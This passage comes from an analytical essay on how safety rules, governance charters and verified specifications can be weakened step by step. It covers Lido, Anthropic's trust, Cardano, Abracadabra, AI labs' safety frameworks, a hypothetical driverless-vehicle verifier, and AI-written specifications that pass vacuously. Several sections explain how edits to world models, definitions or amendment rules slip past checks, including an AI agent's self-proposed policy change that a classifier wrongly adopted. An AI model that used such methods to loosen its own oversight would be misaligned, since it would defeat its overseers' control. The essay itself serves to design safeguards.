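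That example is hypothetical, and the support for dual governance still comes more from its design than from its use. Depositors would have to notice a hostile decision and lock 1 percent of all stETH before the three-day wait ended. Lido's website gives some warning by changing color at 30 percent of the first threshold. As at Term Labs, though, depositors who expect someone else to keep watch may not act in time.

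A large depositor could also misuse the power, since anyone with 10 percent of stETH could freeze every decision, including an urgent repair. The freeze is temporary, and the abuse is limited because the depositor's tokens in the escrow leave Lido automatically once a rage quit begins. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* adds that people who objected with a withdrawal already under way then have to wait another 60 to 180 days for that money.

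Lido's *Governance Stack* says that on-chain actions affecting the Lido protocol pass through this process. Changes to the thresholds need to pass through it too, just as a change to a timelock should have to wait out the timelock.

### Delay for people who cannot leave

The exit window protects Lido's depositors in two ways. They can get their own money out, and the threat of their leaving puts pressure on LDO holders, because Lido takes a share of the rewards on deposits. Airgas's shareholders could also sell on the stock market at any time, but they couldn't all sell together at $70.

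The public has neither protection against an AI system. If the parties to the DNA agreement vote to loosen the risk bound, a laboratory that objects can leave, but people who live near a synthesizer, or anywhere an engineered virus might spread, have nothing to withdraw. For these people, *r* in the formula above is zero, so no delay is long enough.

A delay can still help them, because hospitals could stock up on treatments and researchers could test the new bound. But most of its value depends on somebody being able to cancel the change. If waiting a month gives a 5 percent chance that a court or a veto holder stops a harmful amendment, the delay removes 5 percent of the expected harm. When nobody has the power to stop it, a month's notice only gives people time to prepare, which may do little against a pandemic.

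The parties could give the public something like Lido's escrow by letting national health authorities lengthen the delay before a looser rule takes effect. Objections from three authorities might add a month, and objections from six might add three months. But these objectors would not have to lock up money or leave, so they could easily stall every amendment. A limit on the total delay would prevent that, and the agreement could perhaps require a larger majority if many authorities still objected at the end. Authorities that could only delay an amendment would still have to persuade someone with a vote to block it, so at least one body that represents outsiders should be able to veto a looser rule.

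### Who can change Anthropic's trust

AI developers have tried to build protection for outsiders into their own charters. A charter affects an AI system's rules indirectly, by determining who appoints the directors, who in turn appoint the company's managers. Those managers can often change the company's safety policy without amending the charter.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, divides power among three special kinds of share:

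- The trust holds Class T stock, with which it elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters.

None of these carries a claim on profits. The public bought Class A shares in an offering that Anthropic closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). An outsider can't outvote the founders' share, however many Class A shares they buy, so the kind of purchase that captured Compound's vote would normally fail here.

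The trust is less secure against insiders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to amend it. Two needed the trustees' consent, but the third needed only a supermajority of stockholders, which was to grow as the technology became more powerful. The article called this a failsafe against the trustees. Critics did not know the supermajority's size, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued from such gaps that the trust might have little real power. The terms were still undisclosed four days before the filing, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026).

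The listing documents finally included the trust agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The people the trust is meant to oversee can therefore remove the safeguard together, though an outside investor can't.

Requiring the employees' support is a real check if they disagree with the founders, and many Anthropic employees care about safety. But the two groups are not independent, as k-of-n approval assumes they are. Employees work for a company that the founders lead, and many presumably own shares that would gain from the same decisions that benefit the founders. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor, so someone who resigned over a safety dispute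 and went to a rival laboratory would lose their say in it.

The group of founders can also shrink. A majority of the founders who remain in the company decides how the Class F share votes. Lichtenberg explains that the share disappears only after the number remaining has been below three for 90 days. With three left, two people could direct 50.1 percent of the vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, which would give an outside buyer some influence.

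Neglect can weaken the trust without any amendment. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the listing. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had left one of those seats empty since a resignation in May. It had therefore lost its majority, with three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, one of the other three, could break most ties.

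Even with all its seats filled, the trust affects Claude's rules only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace directors who allow a harmful change, but perhaps not before it causes harm.

### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI's safeguards depend more on public officials. In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The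 foundation's safety committee can order protective measures, including halting a model's release.

At first, the foundation's directors were almost the same people as the company's. The terms therefore barred the safety committee's chair from the company's board and required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not also serve the company. Until a foundation's board has enough such members, the people who can dismiss the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves.

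The attorneys general are entitled to advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance. Notice alone only delays a change, but these officials can also go to court, so they come closer to holding a veto on behalf of people who can't leave. They can also relax the terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

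Such a change would need no vote by the people the safeguards protect. Residents of California and Delaware could vote out an attorney general who agreed to it, but most of the people OpenAI's systems affect live elsewhere.

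## Hip implants, Cardano and safety rules changed in small steps

Vetoes, delays and supermajorities usually apply to one amendment at a time, so a party that could not get a large weakening of the rules approved at once may still achieve it through a series of small amendments.

Suppose the parties to the DNA agreement accept that the verifier will miss one dangerous order in 10,000, and that any amendment raising this rate by 10 percent or more must go to independent review. They then pass 20 amendments that each raise it by 5 percent. The final rate is

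1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times the original, or about one in 3,800, and no reviewer has looked at any of the amendments. Limiting the size of each step only determines how many steps a given weakening takes. Doubling the rate takes 15 amendments at 5 percent each, or eight at 9.9 percent.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Each amendment may have a good reason, and parties who compare it only with the previous version will see a small difference every time. A party that does plan it can keep each step just below the trigger.

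Limiting how often the rules can change slows the process without stopping it. Software for the Lux blockchain, documented on pkg.go.dev, limits changes that could exclude participants to 10 percent of a setting's current value and allows them at most once every 14 days. Twenty-six increases of that size fit into a year and would multiply a setting by almost 12. Unless another rule prevented it, the minimum deposit for helping to run the network could rise from 2,000 units of Lux's currency to nearly 24,000.

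### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, without a clinical trial. DePuy used a route called 510(k), which requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have qualified in the same way. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices.

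Three features of the implant each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The chain of earlier devices led back to three hip implants from before 1976. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their patients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hip implants.

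DePuy recalled its ASR implants in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received one of the two versions, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that the rate of repair surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich, Rothenberg and Wang, 2023) uses the term "predicate creep" for a series of small changes that can end in a device quite unlike the one last tested. Comparing the new device with the original is useful only if the original was acceptable. The devices at the start of the hip implant's chain were unsafe too, so showing that the implant still resembled them would have proved nothing about its safety.

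### What Cardano's script can check

On the Cardano blockchain, a program called the guardrails script checks proposed new values for settings against fixed limits and rejects any outside them before anyone votes. Owners of ada, Cardano's currency, assign their votes to representatives. Network operators also vote on some changes, and a constitutional committee must confirm that most changes comply with the constitution.

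The constitution also contains limits on single steps and on running totals, but people have to apply those:

| Limit | Measured from | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Block size must stay between 24,576 and 122,880 bytes | Fixed values | The script |
| Block size should change by at most 10,240 bytes per five-day period | The current value | Voters and the committee |
| Maximum transaction size must not decrease | The current value | Voters and the committee |
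| The rate at which reserves pay out rewards should vary by at most 10 percent in about a year | A running total | Voters and the committee |
| Treasury withdrawals must stay within an agreed total for each period | A running total | Voters and the committee |

The script has access to the proposed value but not to the existing one or the history of changes, so it cannot calculate the total change over a series of steps. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* describes the limit on total withdrawals as automatic, but the constitution marks it as one the script cannot enforce. The limit for 2025 was 350 million ada, and withdrawals had used 99.1 percent of it by March 2026.

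Fixed limits eventually stop gradual change. From a block size of 90,112 bytes, three full steps and a smaller fourth would reach the ceiling, and the script would reject anything higher. But within the limits, the script allows a jump of any size. One amendment could raise the transaction fee per byte from its minimum to 33 times that amount.

### Amending Cardano's amendment rules

Cardano's voters can also change the script and the voting thresholds. The script keeps the threshold for amending the constitution between 65 and 90 percent of the active votes. It keeps the threshold for changing governance settings, which include the thresholds themselves, between 75 and 90 percent.

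A coalition that wanted to amend the constitution with 55 percent would therefore need to win two votes first. It would have to replace the script with one that permitted a threshold that low, and then lower the threshold, which takes at least 75 percent. It could not submit both proposals together, because each must meet the limits in force on the day it is submitted. This gives opponents some warning. But a coalition that reached 75 percent only briefly could make it easier for a smaller group to pass every later amendment.

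The committee would have to approve both changes, but voters can replace the committee without its consent, and the threshold for doing so can be set as low as 51 percent. If the script and the constitution's text conflict, the script prevails until voters change it. A loosely written script would therefore apply even where it allowed something the text forbade.

These percentages refer to active votes only. In March 2026 representatives held votes for about 15.7 percent of the ada in circulation, so 65 percent of the active votes amounted to roughly a tenth of all ada. The 20 largest representatives held 63.6 percent of the active votes. Over eleven months, 94 percent of the people who had assigned their votes never switched representatives, although switching costs almost nothing. Representatives whose positions gradually move away from their supporters' wishes can therefore expect to keep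 most of their votes.

*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* leaves several questions about self-amendment open:

- which limits a script can enforce and which need human judgment
- whether rules about changing rules should be harder to amend than other rules, or whether that would make the system too rigid
- whether anyone can prove that some properties survive every sequence of amendments, for example that at least one body can always propose a change
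- whether repeated amendments settle down or go round in circles, and whether circling does any harm

The question about sequences matters most when amendments weaken the rules little by little. Checking that each amendment is lawful does not show which rule sets a long series of lawful amendments could produce.

### Abracadabra's quorum

An attacker who changes the amendment rule first can avoid many small steps, and that change may look like routine maintenance. On another blockchain, ZKsync, the proposal *Upgrade Governance Contracts* would have cut the delay before voting from seven days to three and, in the same package, introduced new versions of all the governance contracts. Its proposers described this as an enhancement.

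The rule changed more drastically at Abracadabra, the digital-currency project whose members handed control to a new group in June 2026. 0xmerlin.eth's *Proposal for the Strategic Transition and Stewardship of Abracadabra and $SPELL* passed that month with 5.51 billion votes, well above the quorum of 3 billion. In late September, a proposal to wind the project down received only about 100 million votes and failed.

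*Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the proposal returned in October with one difference, a new quorum of 300 million declared in its own text. It received 396 million votes, and the project treated it as passed. Nobody had voted on the new quorum beforehand, and under the old one the proposal would have failed again.

The new quorum was worth about $26,000 in tokens. A wallet belonging to the project's own treasury cast 296 million votes. The proposal's author cast the other 100 million, nearly all with tokens bought using money that came mostly from the same wallet.

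The proposal's stated reason was that the total supply was just over 1 billion tokens, which would have made a quorum of 3 billion impossible to reach. Former team members held the keys needed to correct the quorum on Snapshot, the voting service, and did not respond, so Snapshot still showed the proposal as rejected. But the supply figure is hard to reconcile with the 5.51 billion votes cast in June, or with the votes of 3 billion to 8.8 billion tokens that DefiLlama's *Magic Internet Money* lists for late 2024 and early 2025. Either most of the voting tokens disappeared within four months, or the proposal counted them differently.

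The people with the most to lose were holders of MIM, Abracadabra's digital currency, which was supposed to stay at one dollar. Harrison's *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims* (2026) reports that the proposal listed $900,000 in assets for 22 million MIM, about four cents each. That total left out the roughly $8.3 million that project wallets had moved away in July. With that money included, each MIM would have been backed by about 42 cents.

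If the old quorum really was unreachable, the project needed a way to change it. It would have been more credible to hold a separate vote on the quorum, with long notice and without the treasury's votes, before anyone proposed a shutdown.

### Revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have repeatedly revised their published safety rules. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The revisions are a record of how safety rules change under commercial pressure, although no machine enforces these documents and each company can amend its own, so there is no shared procedure to capture.

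| Developer | Stricter or broader | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More detailed capability thresholds (2024); regular public risk reports (2026) | Six months between full evaluations instead of three (2024); less protection required against insiders (2025); no more unconditional pledge to pause (2026) |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement becomes a category of its own (2025) | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk; safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) |
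| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels, and new sections on deceptive and manipulative models (2025) | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same (2025) |

The companies gave reasons for many of the looser terms. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed evaluations. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through other policies. It also promised to announce any adjustment it made in response to a rival and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

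Critics objected to the timing, presentation and content of the changes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its security requirement in May 2025, days before it had to meet that requirement. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among its changes. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

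The companies also added risks and procedures to their frameworks, so the record does not show a steady decline. But several of these revisions still count as weakenings under the definition used for enforced specifications, because adding a new category does not offset removing an old one. The total change in any framework is also hard to measure, because its terms have no common unit.

If the clauses about rivals let each company relax its safeguards when another does, each company's baseline moves with the industry. All of them could end up far from where they started, even though none ever made a large change relative to its competitors.

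### A total allowance

In the DNA example, the parties could require a review once the accepted failure rate is 10 percent above its *original* level. The second amendment would then trigger the review, because 1.05² is 1.1025. The enforcer needs no record of past changes and only has to compare the proposed rate with a fixed number, which even Cardano's script could do.

Exemptions are harder to add up. The parties could keep a set of 100 sequences that the original rules refused and test every new version of the rules on them. If each of 20 amendments lets one more sequence through, comparing each version with the previous one shows one difference each time, but comparing the latest version with the original shows 20. The parties should also test the current rules as a whole, because changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, like the three features of the hip implant.

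The parties must also decide how to measure changes after they tighten a rule. Suppose they halve the permitted failure rate and later want to return to the old one. If they measure changes from the original rule, going back uses none of the allowance, even though it doubles the current rate. Measuring from the strictest level so far would protect the improvement, but the parties might then be reluctant to try a stricter rule that they could not easily undo.

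Full comparisons take a lot of work, so the parties could make them every two years and watch for warning signs that are easier to check in between. For medical devices, Lefkovich and colleagues suggest looking for places in a chain where the FDA's product code changes, since a new code usually indicates a new use or technology. They found 50 devices with 15 different codes in the ancestry of one surgical robot. In the DNA agreement, a similar sign might be an amendment that admits a new type of customer or organism.

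The European Union's AI Act also measures some changes from a fixed point. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) explain in *Update Opacity* that a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment if a change goes beyond what the original assessment foresaw and affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Retraining can stay within those limits and still change which outputs users should trust, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying users when a change is large enough to matter to them. To catch gradual change, the system would have to be compared with the version users last heard about, even if there had been ten small updates since.

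These measures do little if an ordinary majority can raise the allowance. The allowance, the baseline and the review trigger need the same protection as the voting rules, with a higher threshold than other amendments and a ban on counting votes on a proposal under a rule it introduces. The ban alone would have defeated Abracadabra's second proposal. But a higher threshold also makes a necessary repair easier to block.

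### When the baseline becomes obsolete

A fixed baseline can go out of date. If Abracadabra's supply did shrink to 1 billion tokens, its quorum of 3 billion could no longer be met. A quorum set as a share of existing tokens would have adjusted automatically.

A limit set as a share or rate can become obsolete too. A verifier that fails once in 10,000 times and receives 10,000 dangerous orders a year misses one on average. If cheaper synthesis raises that to a million dangerous orders a year, the verifier misses 100, even though nobody has amended the agreement. The parties could instead limit the expected number of missed orders, so that the permitted failure rate falls as dangerous orders increase.

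Sometimes the original rule becomes too strict, for instance because a new treatment has made a pathogen much less dangerous. Under a total allowance, the rule can still be loosened, but the amendment goes to reviewers, who can approve it if the evidence is good.

The parties can also adopt a new baseline if they treat this as a major decision. They would review the current rules from scratch, publish the total change since the first version and vote under the higher threshold. If they do this every five years and never exceed the 10 percent allowance in between, the failure rate after 20 years could be 46 percent above the original, compared with 165 percent after 20 annual increases of 5 percent. A party that wanted looser rules would have to win three openly announced votes on the baseline, and the others would know in advance when to pay attention.

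## A verified vehicle controller weakened through its world model and definitions

A party can also loosen a specification by editing something that gives the rule its meaning, while leaving the rule and its baseline unchanged. In a hypothetical example, a city and a delivery company agree that a driverless vehicle must stop at least 2 m short of any person. The vehicle loads only controllers that a verifier has proved to obey this rule.

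The vehicle sees 20 m ahead and takes 0.5 s to react. In the world model, people stand still and the brakes slow the vehicle by 6 m/s², so it loses 6 m/s of speed every second. From a speed of *v*, it travels 0.5*v* before the brakes act and *v*²/(2 × 6) while braking. It must stop within 20 − 2 = 18 m, so

0.5*v* + *v*²/12 ≤ 18

The highest speed that satisfies this is 12 m/s, about 43 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle covers 6 m while reacting and 12 m while braking.

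Now someone changes the braking figure in the model to 8 m/s² and touches nothing else. The condition becomes

0.5*v* + *v*²/16 ≤ 18

and the limit rises to about 13.4 m/s. The verifier accepts a controller that drives at this speed, and its proof is valid, because a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² really would stop in time. But if the real brakes still manage only 6, the vehicle needs about 21.8 m. It hits the person at 4.6 m/s, and anyone who compares the old and new rules will find the same sentence.

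### Three other edits

The braking figure is only one of several things that someone could change. Start again from the original model and add some details:

- **The definition of "person".** The agreement covers every human being. A new definition covers only people at least 1.2 m tall, supposedly to stop the vehicle braking for dogs and litter bins. The sensors can see people of that height from 25 m, but small children only from 20 m.
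- **The modelled hazards.** The reaction time of 0.5 s allows for a failure of the main computer, after which a slower backup takes over. Normally the vehicle reacts in 0.3 s. Someone removes computer failure from the model.
- **The verifier's confidence.** The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² in 99.9 percent of emergency stops and at least 8 in 95 percent. The verifier used to require success in 99.9 percent of stops and now accepts 95.

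| Edit | Highest verified speed | What can happen at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition | 13.9 m/s | The vehicle hits a small child at 6 m/s, even if it brakes fully |
| Fewer hazards | 13.0 m/s | If the main computer fails, the vehicle hits the person at 2.7 m/s |
| Lower confidence | 13.4 m/s | Up to one emergency stop in 20 breaks the rule, instead of one in 1,000 |

The narrower definition is worse than its speed suggests, because a controller no longer has to brake for small children at all.

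A definition can require too little without anyone meaning harm. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write formal specifications, includes a task in which paired numbers must have no common factor. One model required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6, both divisible by 3. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a definition named MaxCorrect, which should require a program to return the largest number in a list but accepts any answer that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Someone who sees only the name MaxCorrect in a rule would have no reason to object.

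### Rules that hold because nothing happens

Suppose the world model assumes that nobody ever enters the road. Every controller then satisfies the rule vacuously, because it never meets a person, and the verifier will accept one that drives at 40 m/s. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive a grant, which holds in any system where nobody sends requests. The paper quotes an earlier finding that about 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that this always pointed to a real problem.

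Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. If the model states both that the brakes always deliver 8 m/s² and that they sometimes deliver only 6, no situation can satisfy it, and any conclusion can be proved from it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports such a contradiction in a formal version of an entry from a mathematical reference work, which an AI reviewer had judged faithful to the original. Mei and Douglas now replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the original conclusion.

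Combined with two other checks, this let through fewer errors than AI review alone. On one collection of statements, 5 of the 105 that Mei and Douglas's method accepted were wrong, compared with 28 of 178 for the model GPT-5.5. But the method flagged 45 percent of the correct statements, compared with 18 percent for GPT-5.5.

The city could run a similar check by changing "2 m" in the rule to "200 m". A vehicle that sees only 20 m ahead cannot stop 200 m short of everyone, so if the verifier still accepts a moving vehicle, the model contains no relevant people. The check would miss a model in which people appear only on streets where the vehicle must drive very slowly. The verifier would reject the 200 m rule for that model, but the original proof would still not cover any encounter at normal speed.

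Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes a real case of a harmful assumption. An AI system writing formal requirements for a hardware queue assumed that nobody would add data while the queue was full. The assumption looked legitimate because it restricted only the queue's users. But it meant that the proofs never covered an overfull queue, and a vacuity check found that two of the requirements had become vacuous.

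Sometimes a program passes verification because there is hardly any rule to satisfy. In one experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, a verifier accepted 99.1 percent of AI-written programs, but 94.7 percent of those it accepted contained no statement of what the result should be. It had checked other things, such as whether the programs would finish. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate, since the system they tested had never asked for such statements. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that tools can largely automate the detection of vacuity (rules that are trivially satisfied) in formal models, but nothing equivalent exists for the handwritten checks on most AI agents.

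### Comparing the whole package

A weakening is defined by what the enforcer accepts, so the general test is to compare the systems it accepts before and after the combined changes to the world model, definitions, rule and verifier.

Reviewing each change in an amendment separately can mislead. Suppose one amendment raises the margin from 2 m to 3 m and the assumed braking from 6 to 8 m/s². The wider margin alone would lower the speed limit to 11.6 m/s, and a summary of the amendment could truthfully begin with that change. Together, the two changes raise the limit to 13.0 m/s, and with real braking of 6 m/s² the vehicle would again hit the person.

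Comparing the rule's text is therefore not enough, even with a solver. AWS's tool for comparing access policies takes two versions of a policy but only one schema, the file that defines the kinds of users, actions and data. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service hides private photos from everyone but their owners. If someone changed how the service decides which photos are private, strangers could see more photos, but the tool would still find the old and new policies equivalent.

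Shashank compares each rule together with its assumptions. It gives verdicts like those of the policy tool, with a simple example of any difference. An earlier version pooled the assumptions from two AI-written sets of requirements, so the assumption about the full queue affected both sides of the comparison, and the tool wrongly certified violated requirements in four cases. Keeping each rule with its own assumptions removed these errors. In tests on four hardware designs, the finished tool certified none of 244 violated requirements, whereas 56 passed when the prover checked only the AI's own version of each requirement. The tool needed a lot of human review, however, and accepted only 31 of 104 formalized requirements on the reference designs without it.

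For the vehicle, the comparison is easy because the controllers differ in a single number. A real controller chooses its speed and steering from camera images, and no general method can decide whether one set of such programs contains another. Some of Shashank's engines timed out on two formulas that multiplied the same quantities in a different order. *VeriContest* (May 2026) concluded that language models could not reliably prove that two full descriptions of a program's output were equivalent. Today's models can probably settle more of these cases, but not all. Shashank labels an unresolved comparison "unknown" and never counts it as agreement, which would be a sensible rule for a safety agreement too.

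The parties can often avoid the general comparison by checking each new controller under both packages. A controller that passes under both can go into use at once, and one that passes only under the new package waits for approval. This doubles the verification work, and someone has to maintain the old package. But it catches a weakening as soon as a controller needs it to pass, even if nobody could have found it by comparing the packages.

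The test cannot distinguish a false model from a corrected one. If the company fits better brakes that do deliver 8 m/s², updating the figure admits the same controllers as the dishonest edit did. Many honest corrections will also loosen some limits and tighten others. If new measurements show that the brakes deliver 8 m/s² on dry roads but only 5 on wet ones, the speed limit should be 13.4 m/s in dry weather and about 11.1 in wet weather. The corrected model is a weakening by definition, since it allows faster driving on dry roads. But rejecting it would let vehicles keep driving at 12 m/s in the rain, where they would need 20.4 m to stop and would hit the person. If controllers have to pass under both the old and new packages, the lower wet limit applies immediately, and the dry limit stays at 12 m/s until reviewers have looked at the evidence.

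### Proof checkers that fix the definitions

Mathematicians have a related problem when they receive proofs from strangers or AI systems, because a proof can be valid but prove a subtly different statement from the one requested. The reference manual for Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, recommends a tool called comparator. The person requesting a proof writes a trusted file with the statement and its definitions. Comparator accepts a submission only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, match that file exactly. The proof may use only permitted axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and in the strictest mode several independently written checkers must accept it. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a similar service and gives an example in which the service rejects a proof of 1 = 1 when the request was for 2 = 2.

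A tool like this would stop the delivery company from submitting a proof based on the 1.2 m definition or on an extra axiom about the brakes. It gives less protection if the trusted file leaves a definition for the submitter to fill in. Reservoir's *Comparator* gives the example of a request to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The submitter is supposed to fill in "true" or "false" but could fill in the hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore calls for an additional reviewer whenever a request leaves such a blank. The vehicle agreement would also need one if it let the company enter its own braking figure.

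Comparator protects against the submitter, but not against whoever writes the trusted file. Lean's manual lists a mistake or a misleading presentation in that file among the remaining risks. The tool can detect that a definition has changed, but not whether the new one is looser. It could prevent changes to the package outside the amendment procedure, but the procedure would still need a way to judge the changes made through it.

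### Letting a program classify changes

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software for AI agents that proposes changes to its own policy. A program, not the proposer, decides whether a change tightens or loosens the policy by comparing the old and new versions on a fixed scale of strictness. A tightening can take effect automatically if it passes a set of tests, but a person has to approve every loosening. In a demonstration, the software proposed lowering the risk-score threshold for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59. The program classified this as a tightening and adopted it.

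This works because proposals can change only items such as thresholds and blocked categories, where the stricter direction is obvious. The risk scores come from a learned component outside the model Soni checked. If someone retrained that component so that an action scoring 0.65 scored 0.55 instead, the action would no longer trigger a notification, even though the threshold had not changed. This is the same problem as with the braking figure, and a classifier applied only to the policy would not detect it.

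*AESP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that spend money, sorts changes into eight listed types. Raising a spending limit requires the owner's face or fingerprint, but adding a new payment address requires only an on-screen confirmation. None of the eight covers, for example, a change to the exchange rate used to compare a payment with the limit. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before a more permissive policy takes effect but applies restrictions at once, on the grounds that refusing an action creates no new security risk. That may be true of office software, but refusing an action in a moving vehicle can create new risk.

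A classifier for the vehicle agreement could count a higher braking figure, a longer sight distance, a shorter reaction time, a lower confidence level, a removed hazard or a narrower definition as a loosening, and send any amendment containing one of these for review. Some of these reviews would be false alarms. For example, an amendment with a 3 m margin and a braking figure of 6.5 m/s² gives a limit just under 12 m/s, which tightens the rule overall for this vehicle, but the classifier would still flag it. Additions to the model also need care, because assuming that people step back when they see the vehicle would make the rule easier to satisfy.

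Soni also supplies deliberately broken versions of the system that the checker has to reject, to show that it can fail one. The city could likewise keep one controller that drives at 12.5 m/s and another that ignores small children. Each of the four edits to the original package would cause the checker to accept at least one of them. The test is easy to run, but an attacker who knows which controllers the city keeps could design an edit that leaves the checker still rejecting both.

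### Who decides how hard the vehicle brakes

The delivery company knows most about its brakes, but it also gains from a higher speed limit. JPMorgan's experience in 2012 is a warning against letting the party bound by a limit control the model behind it. The bank limited value at risk, a model's estimate of how much a portfolio might lose. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study, recounts that one unit exceeded its limit on four days in a row in January. On 30 January the unit switched to a new model, which immediately appeared to halve the risk. The bank soon found that staff had not implemented the new model properly, and went back to the old one.

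Analysts had concluded that the old model overstated the risk, so the change may have begun as an honest correction. But according to a US Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the bank adopted the new model hurriedly while the unit was over its limit, and without the required approval from its regulator. The unit's trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

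US nuclear regulations cover the safety analysis as well as the plant. In eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a "change" to a plant includes a change to an evaluation showing that its equipment will do its job. A related rule for certified reactor designs, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers the methods used in safety analyses. Altering part of a method counts as a departure unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. Switching to a different method also counts, unless the regulator has approved that method for the intended use. Under a similar rule, the company could lower its braking figure without approval but could not raise it to 8. The phrase "essentially the same" could still allow a series of small increases, so the parties should measure the total increase from the original figure.

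Different parts of the package should have different decision-makers. How hard the brakes work is a factual question, so an independent laboratory could answer it better than a vote, provided the city, not the company, chose the laboratory. Who counts as a person and how much risk is acceptable are questions of value, so changing the definition or the confidence level should require the same consent as changing the rule. Anyone who discovers a new hazard should be able to get it added quickly, but the company should not be able to remove one on its own.

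The evidence needed depends on the confidence level. Suppose the company wants the figure raised to 8 m/s² and the brakes have to reach it in 99.9 percent of emergency stops. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the laboratory would need about 3,000 successful stops in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. A hundred successful stops would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent. The tests would also have to include worn tires, heavy loads and wet roads about as often as they occur in service, and the company should not choose the conditions.

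Doing without a world model would avoid the question of who controls it. Dalrymple and colleagues put this option at the top of their scale of approaches, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. No moving vehicle could meet that specification, because its brakes fail in some possible worlds.

For systems that do depend on a model, Dalrymple and colleagues note that its assumptions may hold only part of the time, and recommend that people be able to audit the relevant parts or monitor them while the system runs. The vehicle could estimate the road's grip during ordinary braking and slow down whenever it was too low for the verified speed. This might reveal a mistaken braking figure before an emergency stop. The software that estimates the grip would also become part of the package, and changes to it would need the same review as changes to the braking figure.

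## Private Cloud Compute and proof that a machine runs the rules now in force

An amendment has no effect on a machine that still runs the old rules. If the city and the delivery company lower the speed limit for wet roads, a vehicle that never loads the new package will keep driving at 12 m/s in the rain. The city can detect this through attestation, which is evidence from the vehicle's hardware. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes this evidence as a report containing measurements of the software, such as a hash of the code, and details of the hardware, such as the processor model and firmware version.

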